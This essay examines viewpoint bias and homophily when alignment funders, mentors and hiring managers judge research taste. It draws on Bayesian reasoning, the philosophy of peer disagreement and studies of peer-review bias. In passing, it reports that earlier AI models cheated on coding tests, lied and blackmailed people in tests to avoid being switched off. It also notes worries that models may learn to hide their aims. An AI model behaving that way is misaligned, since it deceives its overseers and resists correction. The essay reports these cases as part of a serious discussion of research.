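# Homophily and viewpoint bias when senior researchers judge others' research taste

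## What research taste is and who judges it

Research taste is the ability to choose problems, approaches and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. In AI alignment, which is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, funders, mentors and hiring managers often have to judge a researcher's taste before the researcher has any results. They may give extra credit to people who share their views about how hard alignment is or which methods can help with it. Shared views are sometimes fair evidence of good judgment, so it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision whether the extra credit was deserved or biased.

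Suppose a recent graduate applies for a year's funding to train a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and then test whether a second team can find the goal by inspecting the model. Two evaluators read the application. The first thinks experiments on current models will be enough to solve alignment, and rates the applicant's taste highly because the question is sharp, the answer will come within months, and developers could use it. The second thinks alignment needs new theory because future systems will differ from current ones in the respects that matter, and concludes that the applicant has poor taste for choosing a tractable problem over an important one. A mathematician then applies for funding to work out what it means for a system to have a goal at all, and this time the second evaluator is impressed and the first is not. Both evaluators have judged the applicants' taste before either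 applicant has done any of the work.

Researchers also argue about taste in public. John Wentworth, who works on theory, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field was "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are easier to work on. One later reviewer scored the post at −4 and thought most of it was Wentworth, who likes physics-style approaches, complaining that the average alignment researcher's taste differs from his. Another reviewer gave it +4 and found its account of streetlighting insightful.

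### The terms

An evaluator is anyone who decides whether a researcher gets funding, a place or a job. A worldview is a person's linked beliefs about how hard alignment is, how AI will develop and which kinds of research can help. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability has a reason to doubt that lessons from today's models will apply to later ones. An agenda is a line of research together with the premises that would make it useful.

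Execution quality is how well a researcher carries out work on the chosen problem. The graduate in the example might write clean code and run careful controls, and the theory-minded evaluator could acknowledge this but still call the problem a poor choice.

In the narrow sense, research taste is the ability to choose good problems, which is roughly how Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defined it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The wider sense also includes skill in designing experiments and reading their results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, calls the first ability strategic taste and the second tactical taste. Evaluators with opposed worldviews disagree mostly about strategic taste. They should find it easier to agree about tactical taste, since they can recognize a badly confounded experiment whatever they believe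 about superintelligence.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with, and favour, people like oneself. Viewpoint bias is giving a person or proposal more credit for agreeing with the evaluator than the agreement warrants as evidence. An evaluator can therefore give some weight to agreement without being biased. A team of like-minded people doesn't prove that whoever chose them showed viewpoint bias, because applicants mostly approach mentors whose work they already admire, and that alone would fill a mentor's group with people who share the mentor's views.

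Nepotism, which is favour towards friends, relatives and colleagues, is different from viewpoint bias. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the independent researcher Alex Altair described vetting applicants to a new team. Someone Altair already knew was "just so much easier" to assess than a stranger from the internet. That advantage comes from acquaintance, so an old colleague would have it even if they disagreed with Altair about everything. In practice the two are hard to separate. The article describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, so the people an evaluator knows are often people who think like the evaluator.

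Demographic bias occurs when a rating changes with an applicant's sex, race, age or origin. A judge can show demographic bias between two applicants with identical views, and viewpoint bias between two with identical backgrounds.

The third, ordinary disagreement, is the hardest to separate. An evaluator may reject a proposal after concluding, on good grounds, that its central premise is false, and this isn't bias even if the conclusion is wrong. One test is to imagine the same applicant, with the same record and equally good arguments, reaching the opposite conclusion about alignment. If the rating falls further than the evaluator's evidence against that conclusion can justify, the excess is viewpoint bias. Nobody can observe this second applicant, so studies of bias need many decisions, or an experiment that varies only the stated view.

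### The split over how hard alignment is

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous quantities of human text. They then shape its behaviour with further training, including reinforcement learning, which leads the model to favour outputs that earn a high score. Alignment researchers want the model to do what people intend, even once it is more capable than the people who check it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recalled in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that earlier models cheated on coding tests and lied, and that most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being switched off. Researchers could see all of these failures, but they disagree about others that might be hidden from them.

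Olah once drew a scale of how difficult the whole problem might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to something like P versus NP, an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that if developers need only train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam-engine end and they will probably manage. He thought nobody had yet seen much evidence against Apollo-level difficulty.

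The case for optimism rests on the results developers have had so far. Leike describes automated auditing, in which one model puts another into a tempting situation and a third judges how the tested model behaves. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months in 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one class of misbehaviour, which includes blackmail. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that progress has been smooth, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.

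Hubinger accepts most of the evidence but denies that it covers the hard part of the problem. He pointed out that, up to late 2025, misaligned models had been easy to catch, often because they wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. His greatest worry was reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which he expected to favour systems that gather resources and hide their aims. Developers had done little such training when he wrote. Leike agrees that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved, but he thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. The two men work at the same company and from most of the same facts, so they differ largely in how far they extrapolate.

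Hubinger's recommendations include interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that exceed them) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). Nearly all the work he recommends is experimental, so a person can believe that alignment is very hard and still back the graduate in the opening example. The theory-minded evaluator also believes that experiments on present systems will miss what matters.

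Altair gives a reason for it in *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay on the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could make progress on important questions without testing each step empirically. Altair hopes for similar progress on agents, though he concedes that experience must first point researchers towards the right concepts. An experimentalist can fairly reply that nobody yet knows which concepts those are.

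Each agenda rests on premises of this kind, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists many of them. The largest agenda is iterative alignment, which repeatedly adjusts a model's behaviour through its outputs. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time workers pursue it. Its usefulness depends on several assumptions, including that progress will stay smooth and that a model's first attempt to deceive its trainers will not be skilful. Researchers in the control agenda assume nearly the opposite. They expect early powerful systems to be misaligned and to try to subvert their safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work out of those systems anyway. An evaluator who rejects either agenda's premises can consider a project in it well executed but nearly worthless.

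Evaluators have no settled ranking of research agendas to appeal to. For *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, universities and civil society assessed 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. The survey started from considerable uncertainty about which directions reduce risk most for a given effort, and it warned that funders without guidance may favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing paradigms. People are also unsure what their colleagues think. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) polled readers of a forum for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* because the people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. An evaluator who calls a view eccentric may therefore be misjudging how many colleagues hold it.

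### Why evaluators judge taste early and indirectly

Olah observes that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. To get feedback faster, he suggests writing down a list of ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. These ratings take little effort to get, but they also reflect the mentor's own taste, and Olah warns in the same essay that the people around a researcher strongly influence what that researcher finds promising. Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, told Olah that most of his mistakes in research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but cautioned against survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed seldom tell the story.

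Even a finished project may leave the question open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where success has no clear criterion and reasonable experts disagree. Alignment is full of fuzzy tasks. Researchers want to know whether a very capable system would behave badly if it had the chance to do serious harm, but nobody can safely run that test. They measure substitutes instead, such as a model's honesty in an evaluation or its behaviour in a toy setting, and then have to judge how well these predict the real case. Bowkis and colleagues include steering research, and specifically deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called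 the luminiferous aether, until experiment and a better theory forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes as safely, because the decisive experiment could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

Leike is more hopeful about measurement. Automated auditing scores the alignment of current models, and researchers on scalable oversight can calculate how much of the gap between weak and full supervision a method closes. An evaluator can use these numbers to tell whether a researcher is making progress within an agenda, but not whether the agenda will help with systems that people can no longer check. The two evaluators in the example disagreed about that second question.

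Wentworth describes what can follow from this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob takes on an easier problem and produces small but tangible outputs, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. They can see that he has produced something, but not whether it matters for human survival. Wentworth admits that on this model the easy problems might still be the right ones. This weakens the story as an argument against Bob's taste, but it still explains well why output is a poor guide to anyone's taste.

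Citations mostly measure attention, so they don't solve the problem of judging research taste. The developers of TastyBench ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations, and asked language models to predict the order. They came to doubt this measure because citation speed may reflect researchers' prestige or access to computing power, and a sample of published papers leaves out most of the ideas that failed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores language models on how well they anticipate the problems and methods that a research community goes on to choose, but states that a close match does not imply better research. A researcher who foresaw that the community was about to take a wrong turn would do badly on such a test.

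That leaves the opinion of experienced people, who often disagree about which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found this among AI safety researchers.

### The evaluators

Foundations decide which people and organisations get grants. The best known in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Many of the other donors belong to the same circle, which has strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Grantmakers usually judge the plan and the person together, often from a written application.

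Fellowships decide who enters the field. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants at this stage have the shortest records, so selectors have the least other evidence to weigh against their impressions of an applicant's taste.

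Safety teams inside AI companies decide whom to hire, and their managers influence which projects go ahead. Anthropic's alignment team holds a research brainstorming interview, where interviewers see a candidate's ideas before anyone could test them. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic alone, several organised around a single agenda such as interpretability or control. A candidate for one of those teams faces a manager whose career already depends on that agenda's premises. Non-profit research groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research make similar hiring decisions on a smaller scale.

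Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, both employ researchers and fund work elsewhere. The institute's Canadian counterpart also funds technical research. At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, programme directors shape whole lines of research. According to Transformer, one of them, David Dalrymple, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress in alignment. An evaluator whose views change that much could reasonably rate the same proposal differently a month later, even though the applicant's taste had not changed.

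## When agreement is evidence of good judgment

An evaluator can defend giving extra credit for agreement by arguing that good researchers reach true views more often than weak ones. If the evaluator's own view is probably true, then someone who shares it is more likely to be a good researcher. People often reason this way, and they are often right to. A physics department would think less of a candidate who had designed a perpetual motion machine, and nobody would call this viewpoint bias. The argument is much weaker in alignment, because both premises are much less certain there.

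### The premises

Good researchers are probably right more often, at least on some questions. Someone who can tell which approaches will work should also have better-than-average views about why they work. But the views that divide alignment researchers are mostly about systems nobody has built yet, so even hundreds of successful experiments may have given a researcher no feedback on those views.

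Disagreement among good researchers also limits how strong this premise can be. If good researchers had an 80% chance of reaching the true view on some question, about 80% of them should hold the same view. If they split evenly, only half of them are right, whichever side is right. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen (2014) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that because philosophers have failed to reach consensus on important questions, their methods can't reliably find the truth about them. An evaluator who replies that the good alignment researchers do agree, because the people on the other side aren't good, is assuming the conclusion of their own argument.

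The premise also depends on people reaching their views through their own judgment. A student who picks up a true view from a supervisor has not shown any ability by doing so. If everyone on a fellowship has heard the same view from the same mentors, the weak fellows may hold it as often as the good ones, in which case agreement doesn't help identify who is good.

Every evaluator will accept the other premise, that their own view is probably true, because people don't hold views they think are probably false. The more important question is how probable the view is. Dalrymple's revised estimate of extinction risk shows how far a well-informed evaluator's beliefs can move. A worldview is also less certain than the beliefs that make it up. Someone who is 90% sure of each of three unrelated claims should be only about 73% sure that all three are true. Beliefs about alignment are related, which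 raises the figure, but nobody should be surer of a whole worldview than of the belief in it they are least sure of.

### The inference in numbers

Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether experiments on today's models will teach developers most of what they need to align much more capable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates are good, and that good candidates hold the true view with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.5, which is no better than chance.

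Let c be the evaluator's confidence in their own view. A good candidate will agree with the evaluator if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c). A weak candidate agrees with probability 0.5 whatever the truth is. At 90% confidence, the formula gives 0.74 for a good candidate. Out of 100 candidates, then, the evaluator should expect 37 good ones and 25 weak ones to agree, which means that 60% of the agreeing candidates are good. Of the 38 who disagree, 13 are good, or 34%. The same calculation, which is an application of Bayes' theorem for updating probabilities on evidence, gives these results at other levels of confidence:

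| Evaluator's confidence in the view | Chance that someone who holds the view is good | Chance that someone who rejects it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 34% | 60% |

An evaluator at 50% has no reason to favour either candidate. The evaluator in the bottom row is 90% sure that the view is false, and so ranks the same two candidates in the opposite order. The two evaluators who disagree have both reasoned correctly from what they believe. The same could have been true of the two evaluators who read the applications from the graduate and the mathematician.

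Even an evaluator who knew that the view was true shouldn't dismiss a candidate for rejecting it, because that candidate would still have a 29% chance of being good. Other evidence can easily outweigh a disagreement. Suppose an applicant has a record that a good researcher would be ten times as likely to have as a weak one. Before learning the applicant's views, the evaluator should put the chance that the applicant is good at 91%. If the evaluator is 90% confident in the view, learning that the applicant disagrees should lower this to 84%. Views can make much more difference for fellowship applicants, who have short records.

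A small difference in estimated quality can still decide who gets a place. At 60% confidence, candidates who agree with the evaluator are only six percentage points more likely to be good than those who disagree. But if the evaluator knows nothing else about them and ranks them by their chance of being good, every candidate who agrees ranks above every candidate who disagrees. If there are few places, they all go to people who agree. There is a 40% chance that the evaluator's view is false, and in that case the rejected candidates who disagree will include about 40 of the 50 good ones.

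### How a valid inference becomes bias

Overconfidence is the simplest way to go wrong. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure of a view, but their evidence supports only 60%. They will give a candidate who disagrees a 34% chance of being good, when the evidence justifies 47%. That 13-point gap is viewpoint bias, even though the evaluator did the arithmetic correctly and has nothing against the candidate.

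Evaluators can also count one disagreement several times. An applicant who doubts that AI progress will be smooth may therefore also doubt that lessons from current models will last and that automated auditing is a good guide to later systems. An evaluator who is 90% sure of the opposite on each question might see three separate mistakes. At that confidence, each independent disagreement roughly halves the odds that an applicant is good, so three would lower the chance to 12%. But this applicant made at most one mistake and reasoned consistently from it, so the correct figure is still 34%. Counting three shared beliefs separately would likewise raise the chance for an applicant who agrees to 76% instead of 60%. An evaluator could make the same mistake on a scoring form by marking an applicant down for the importance of the problem, the soundness of the plan and the promise of the person,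 all because of one disagreement.

Disagreement is evidence about the evaluator's view as well as about the candidate, which is easy to overlook. In the example, an evaluator who starts out 90% sure should drop to 83% after one candidate of unknown quality disagrees. If four in a row disagree, each having thought about the question independently, the evaluator should be only 43% sure and should slightly favour candidates who reject the view. An evaluator who marks down all four and stays at 90% has ignored the evidence against their own view.

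### When applicants know what the evaluator thinks

So far the candidates have said what they believe, but real applicants often know an evaluator's views and have a reason to appear to share them. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model a similar situation for newspapers. Readers can't directly observe how accurate a newspaper is, so, like the evaluator, they judge it partly by whether its stories fit what they already believe. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sceptical reader may reasonably conclude that it has poor information.

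Some evidence suggests that readers judge the news this way. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of American conservatives thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15% of liberals. More than 35% of liberals thought the same of National Public Radio, compared with fewer than 20% of conservatives. Each group may have been reasoning properly from its own beliefs, as in the top and bottom rows of the table.

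Their model has two kinds of newspaper. Excellent newspapers always know the truth and print it. Ordinary newspapers get a signal that is right with a certain probability, and their owners decide what to print, hoping readers will think the newspaper is excellent. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and readers are 70% sure of one of two possible answers. Readers then expect an excellent newspaper to print the popular answer 70% of the time. An honest ordinary newspaper would print it only 62% of the time, because some of its signals are wrong. If readers never find out the truth, owners of ordinary newspapers close this gap by sometimes printing the popular answer when their signal favours the unpopular one. With these numbers, the model's formula implies that they do this for 21% of such signals. This happens even though readers want only the truth, owners want only profit, and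 everybody might be better off without the slant.

Once this has happened, readers can't judge a paper's quality by whether they agree with it, because they agree with excellent and ordinary papers equally often. The same could happen with grant applications. If weak applicants learn to present the favoured view as often as good applicants sincerely hold it, agreement is no longer evidence of an applicant's quality. An evaluator who still rewards it would be biased, however good their reasons for holding the view.

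In the model, slanting becomes riskier as readers become more likely to learn the truth later, so the owners slant less, and above a certain probability they report honestly. Competing newspapers can also reduce the slant by exposing false reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little bias in weather forecasts or predictions of sports results, and more in reports on a foreign war or on the science of global warming, where the outcome is hard to observe or comes much later. They point out that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their home teams when they forecast results. Claims about whether an agenda will help to align superintelligence are much more like reports on global warming than like weather forecasts.

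The model leaves out a lot that matters to applicants. It assumes that the best sources never slant what they report, and that the rest care only about their reputation with their audience. But some researchers would rather lose a grant than misstate their views, and others openly enjoy disagreeing with funders. The model therefore gives a reason to expect some slanting in applications, but no estimate of how much.

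### How sure an evaluator should be

All these calculations depend on the evaluator's confidence, and philosophers disagree about how confident people should be when others who seem equally able reach the opposite conclusion. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you would have expected, before thinking about the question, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed.

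Elga's main argument is about two friends who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% sure of being right in every dispute. After many races, this friend would conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without checking any results. Elga calls this absurd. An evaluator would be doing the same if they decided after years of arguments with theorists that theorists have poor taste, when nothing in those years had shown who was right.

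Sometimes a disagreement is good evidence that the other person is wrong. If a friend works out that your half of a modest restaurant bill is $280, you can assume the friend has made a mistake, because you know from experience that answers that seem crazy are usually wrong. You can't assume this if the friend finds your answer equally crazy and each of you has been right in about half of your past disputes of this kind. An experimentalist and a theorist who each find the other's position absurd may be in a similar situation, but they have no past disputes with known answers to look back on.

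Elga argues that his view doesn't rule out firm opinions on controversial questions, though it seems to. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it and doesn't have to treat her as a peer. Elga accepts that on many controversial questions, the people you count as peers will tend to share your views.

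This could explain a good deal of homophily among alignment researchers even if everyone has followed Elga's rule. An evaluator may think an applicant is wrong about how smooth progress will be, whether models will learn to hide their aims and what interpretability can achieve, and so discount the applicant's opinion of a new agenda. But nobody has checked the answers to those questions either. The applicant can discount the evaluator's opinion on the same grounds, and if one underlying belief explains all the disagreements, the evaluator is counting that belief several times. Declaring yourself the better judge after many disputed horse races would be absurd, and it is hard to see why doing so after many disputed questions about AI would be more reasonable.

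Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle called Independence. When you decide how much weight to give someone's opinion about a claim P, you should do so in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind [your] initial belief about P". Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts who deny P by saying that P is true, so they must be wrong. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't discount the second's answer on the grounds that the correct answer is $43.

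Independence still allows you to discount people for other reasons. In an example from Christensen, a man at a music contest thinks a boy called Aksel played best, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. You can set the man's opinion aside because of what you know about parents, without relying on your own opinion of the performance. When judging philosophers on the other side of a dispute, Christensen looks at their education, their command of the literature and their skill in argument, and ignores their views on the disputed question and closely related ones. On this approach, Ann couldn't rely so heavily on the list of other things Beth has got wrong.

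Two sides can disagree about so much that they share little basis for judging each other's reliability. Christensen gives the example of people who reject evolution because they think certain ancient texts are more reliable than science. Their common ground with a biologist is too small to show that they are good judges of the question, so their disagreement needn't lower the biologist's confidence. Alignment researchers with opposed worldviews have far more in common, because they can usually agree about how well someone has done a piece of work. An evaluator who sees that an applicant does good work therefore has some reason to take the applicant's worldview seriously.

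An evaluator can still find apparently independent reasons to dismiss the other side. One might suspect that researchers at AI companies think alignment is easy because their salaries depend on it, and another that theorists think it is hard because they have built their careers on that belief. Christensen discusses similar suspicions about economists, who might favour conservative conclusions because they are well off, or liberal ones because universities mostly hire liberals. Such suspicions may be correct, but Christensen warns that people are likely to overestimate how strong their reasons for discrediting opponents are, because discrediting them indirectly supports what they already believe.

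In *Online Papers*, a summary of his own work, Kelly rejects Independence. He objects that giving peers equal weight neglects the original evidence. Christensen discusses a version of this objection in which two peers share evidence that supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One correctly arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they give each other equal weight, both move to 0.5, as though it made no difference that one of them had read the evidence correctly. In another case, the peers start at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8, although their evidence still supports only 0.2. Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on all their evidence, including what they started with.

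Christensen agrees that two people can't make a bad belief reasonable by compromising, but replies that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to the disagreement itself. Whoever misread the original evidence still has a separate reason to change their mind. Christensen also compares disagreement to a drug trial in which someone has a 50% chance of having taken a drug that ruins their algebra without their noticing. They should be less sure of their answers even if they took the placebo and every answer is correct, because feeling sure is no evidence that they didn't take the drug.

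Philosophers haven't settled the matter. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, views like Elga's and Christensen's have had a largely negative reception, although Christensen notes that even opponents usually concede cases like the restaurant bill. The dispute affects which row of the table an evaluator should use. If good researchers are divided about a view and the evaluator must give both sides equal weight, the evaluator should be near 50% and give no extra credit for agreement. Kelly's position allows more confidence, but only if the evaluator has judged the evidence correctly, and an evaluator who has misjudged it will usually feel just as entitled to be confident. The safest reason to mark an applicant down is therefore a specific mistake in the applicant's reasoning, especially one that people who share the applicant's view would also recognise.

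### Experiments on agreement and judged quality

Experimenters can test whether agreement changes people's judgments of quality by giving them versions of a paper that differ only in their conclusions. Mahoney (1977) did this in *Publication Prejudices* with 75 guest reviewers for a journal that strongly supported behaviourist psychology, and 67 of them returned a review. Mahoney asked them to referee a short paper about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Some psychologists said it did, while behaviourists almost uniformly denied it.

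The paper described an invented experiment with preschool children and puzzles. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist position. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data contradicted it. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them as supporting behaviourism for one group and contradicting it for the other.

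On a scale from 0 to 6, referees who saw supportive results rated the methods 4.2 on average, and referees who saw contrary results rated the same methods 2.4. The average recommendation was 3.2 for the supportive version, which roughly meant acceptance after revisions, and 1.8 for the contrary one, which meant rejection or major revision. Ratings of the topic's relevance barely differed, at 5.2 and 4.9, so the referees didn't simply mark down everything about the contrary paper.

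A typing error gave Mahoney an unplanned second test. The methods section said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who saw supportive results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who saw contrary results. Looking harder at a surprising finding is reasonable. But a referee who looks for errors mainly in work they disagree with will mostly find them there, and may then take the errors as further evidence that people who disagree are careless, even though the disagreement is what prompted the search.

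The study has important weaknesses. Each version had only about 14 referees, and the difference in methods ratings could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them. Referees also rated the ambiguous papers harshly whichever side the discussion section took, with average recommendations of 0.5 and 1.4, so they were reacting to ambiguous results as well as unwelcome ones. They hardly agreed about the methods. The correlation between their ratings was 0.03, although they had predicted 0.69.

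A larger trial found a similar pattern in reviewers' preference for positive findings. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a paper, which reported either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. This shows that results can affect how reviewers rate methods, but reviewers may like positive findings without having any prior opinion on the question. The size of such effects is also uncertain. Discover, a science magazine, reported on a later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions and noted that earlier studies had generally found larger effects.

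Unlike these studies, Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) compared referees from opposing camps. Koehler asked graduate students in the sciences to rate research reports that either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs, then surveyed parapsychologists and sceptics, who disagree about whether extrasensory perception exists. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary, scientists rated experiments more highly when the findings fitted their beliefs. The effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. In both the student ratings and the survey, it was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

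These results don't prove that the scientists were irrational. Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point about an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing and better done when the studies supported their own opinion. Psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence of bias, but a Bayesian would also trust a study less if its result seemed unlikely. Koehler's analysis found that the scientists' ratings might be defensible on the same grounds. That defence holds only to the extent that the scientists had good reasons for their confidence, and the parapsychologists and the sceptics could not both have been right about extrasensory perception.

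## Reviewers' preference for work that resembles their own

Mahoney's referees reacted to results. A grant application has no results yet, but reviewers can still recognise the methods and assumptions of their own school of thought in it, and rate it higher for that reason. The sociologists Travis and Collins observed grant committees in Britain and called this preference cognitive particularism in *New Light on Old Boys* (1991).

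Sociologists of science call a judgment particularistic when it depends on who did the work, and universalistic when it depends only on the work itself. Critics of peer review had mostly worried about institutional particularism, in which reviewers favour friends, former students or people from their own university. Wennerås and Wold later measured this in a Swedish fellowship competition, where reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In cognitive particularism, reviewers favour applicants who share their view of how to study the subject, and whom they may never have met. Because these reviewers look only at the content of the proposal, they can sincerely believe that they are impartial.

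Travis and Collins thought the debate about old boys had focused on the less interesting problem, because that kind of favouritism would have little effect on the overall direction of science. Suppose two universities each employ ten experimentalists and ten theorists. A committee that favours one university treats the other unfairly, but it still funds the same mix of experiment and theory. If the committee favours experimentalists, theory shrinks at both universities. This difference is smaller when a whole school of thought works at one university, because favouring that university then also favours that school of thought.

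### What Travis and Collins observed

According to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018), committee members deciding on physics grants at the Science and Engineering Research Council, once a major public funder of British university research, thought it crucial to know which camp a referee came from. Outside referees had written reports on each proposal before the committees met. One member said of these reports, "It's a club", and added that it didn't move with the times much. On another occasion, when all the reports on a proposal came from a single camp, a member asked the organisers to get more because the referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

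These members evidently believed that referees favoured their own camps, and tried to correct for it. But the people making the correction may belong to camps too. The member who complained about mutual admiration might have been a neutral scientist who had noticed that every referee shared a doubtful assumption, or a rival who wanted a hostile report, and an observer in the room can't easily tell which.

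An observer also can't see how a different committee would have treated the same proposal, and has no independent measure of how good it was. Travis and Collins used the remarks they observed as illustrations. The remarks are good evidence that committee members think in terms of camps, but not of how often this changed a decision. Even the reasons people give may mislead. *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011) describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted published psychology articles to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, and reviewers cited serious methodological flaws, so an observer who heard only those reasons would have thought the dispute was about methods.

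*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants in a French hospital research programme. Of these, 49 had experienced or suspected conflicts of interest related to scientific disciplines, and 28 had experienced or suspected rivalry or cronyism. Reviewers reported disciplinary conflicts slightly more often (34 of 65) than applicants did, so disappointed applicants don't explain the difference. These are still impressions, and people may find it easier to admit to a disciplinary loyalty than to helping a friend.

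### How panellists define excellence

For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. She drew on research that included 81 interviews with people who had served in five competitions. One panellist, who had no close connection to the applicant, saw excellence in a project on food when the others didn't. The panellist suspected that this was because the project resonated with their own life and interests, and said that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". Another liked a proposal on the history of dance and explained, "I'm an avid dance person".

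Most panellists were probably less aware of what attracted them. In HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia*, Lamont argues that panellists aim to be fair but take their ideas of excellence from their own networks of colleagues, so they may assume that what appeals to them is best. Disciplines also teach their members to value different things. In related work, Lamont and two colleagues found that humanists tended to praise original data or an original overall approach, while social scientists tended to praise original methods. Two panellists who both value originality can therefore disagree about whether a proposal is original.

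According to History News Network's *How Do Historians Think?*, which discusses the six disciplines Lamont examined, historians and economists agree among themselves more than scholars in philosophy, English, anthropology and political science do. Historians recognise common standards of good craftsmanship, while economists share a culture of mathematical formalism. Such agreement makes decisions easier, but it doesn't prove that they are right. For example, a panel of economists might agree to reject a good proposal because it contained no mathematics.

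Panels have unwritten rules that restrain these preferences. According to n+1's *Rate Your Professors*, members are expected not to vote on their own students or rivals, to defer to colleagues who know a field better, and to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's discipline. An economist who follows the last rule, which Lamont calls cognitive contextualisation, won't mark down an anthropologist's proposal for having no equations.

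The rules work best between disciplines. Within a discipline, schools may disagree about what its standards should be. If a panel defers to its only philosopher on philosophy, it judges philosophy by the standards of one school. Recusal doesn't help either, because it removes reviewers with personal ties and leaves those who merely share the applicant's assumptions. To apply cognitive contextualisation, evaluators in alignment would also have to decide first whether theorists and experimentalists belong to separate fields with separate standards or are giving rival answers to the same question.

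Most of the panellists thought their process was fair. Printculture's *Learn to Think Like a Professor in Two Hours or Less!* complains that Lamont stays close to the participants' point of view. The panellists' confidence is evidence that they took the rules seriously, but finding out how well the rules worked would require comparing decisions across panels.

### Reviewers' closeness to authors

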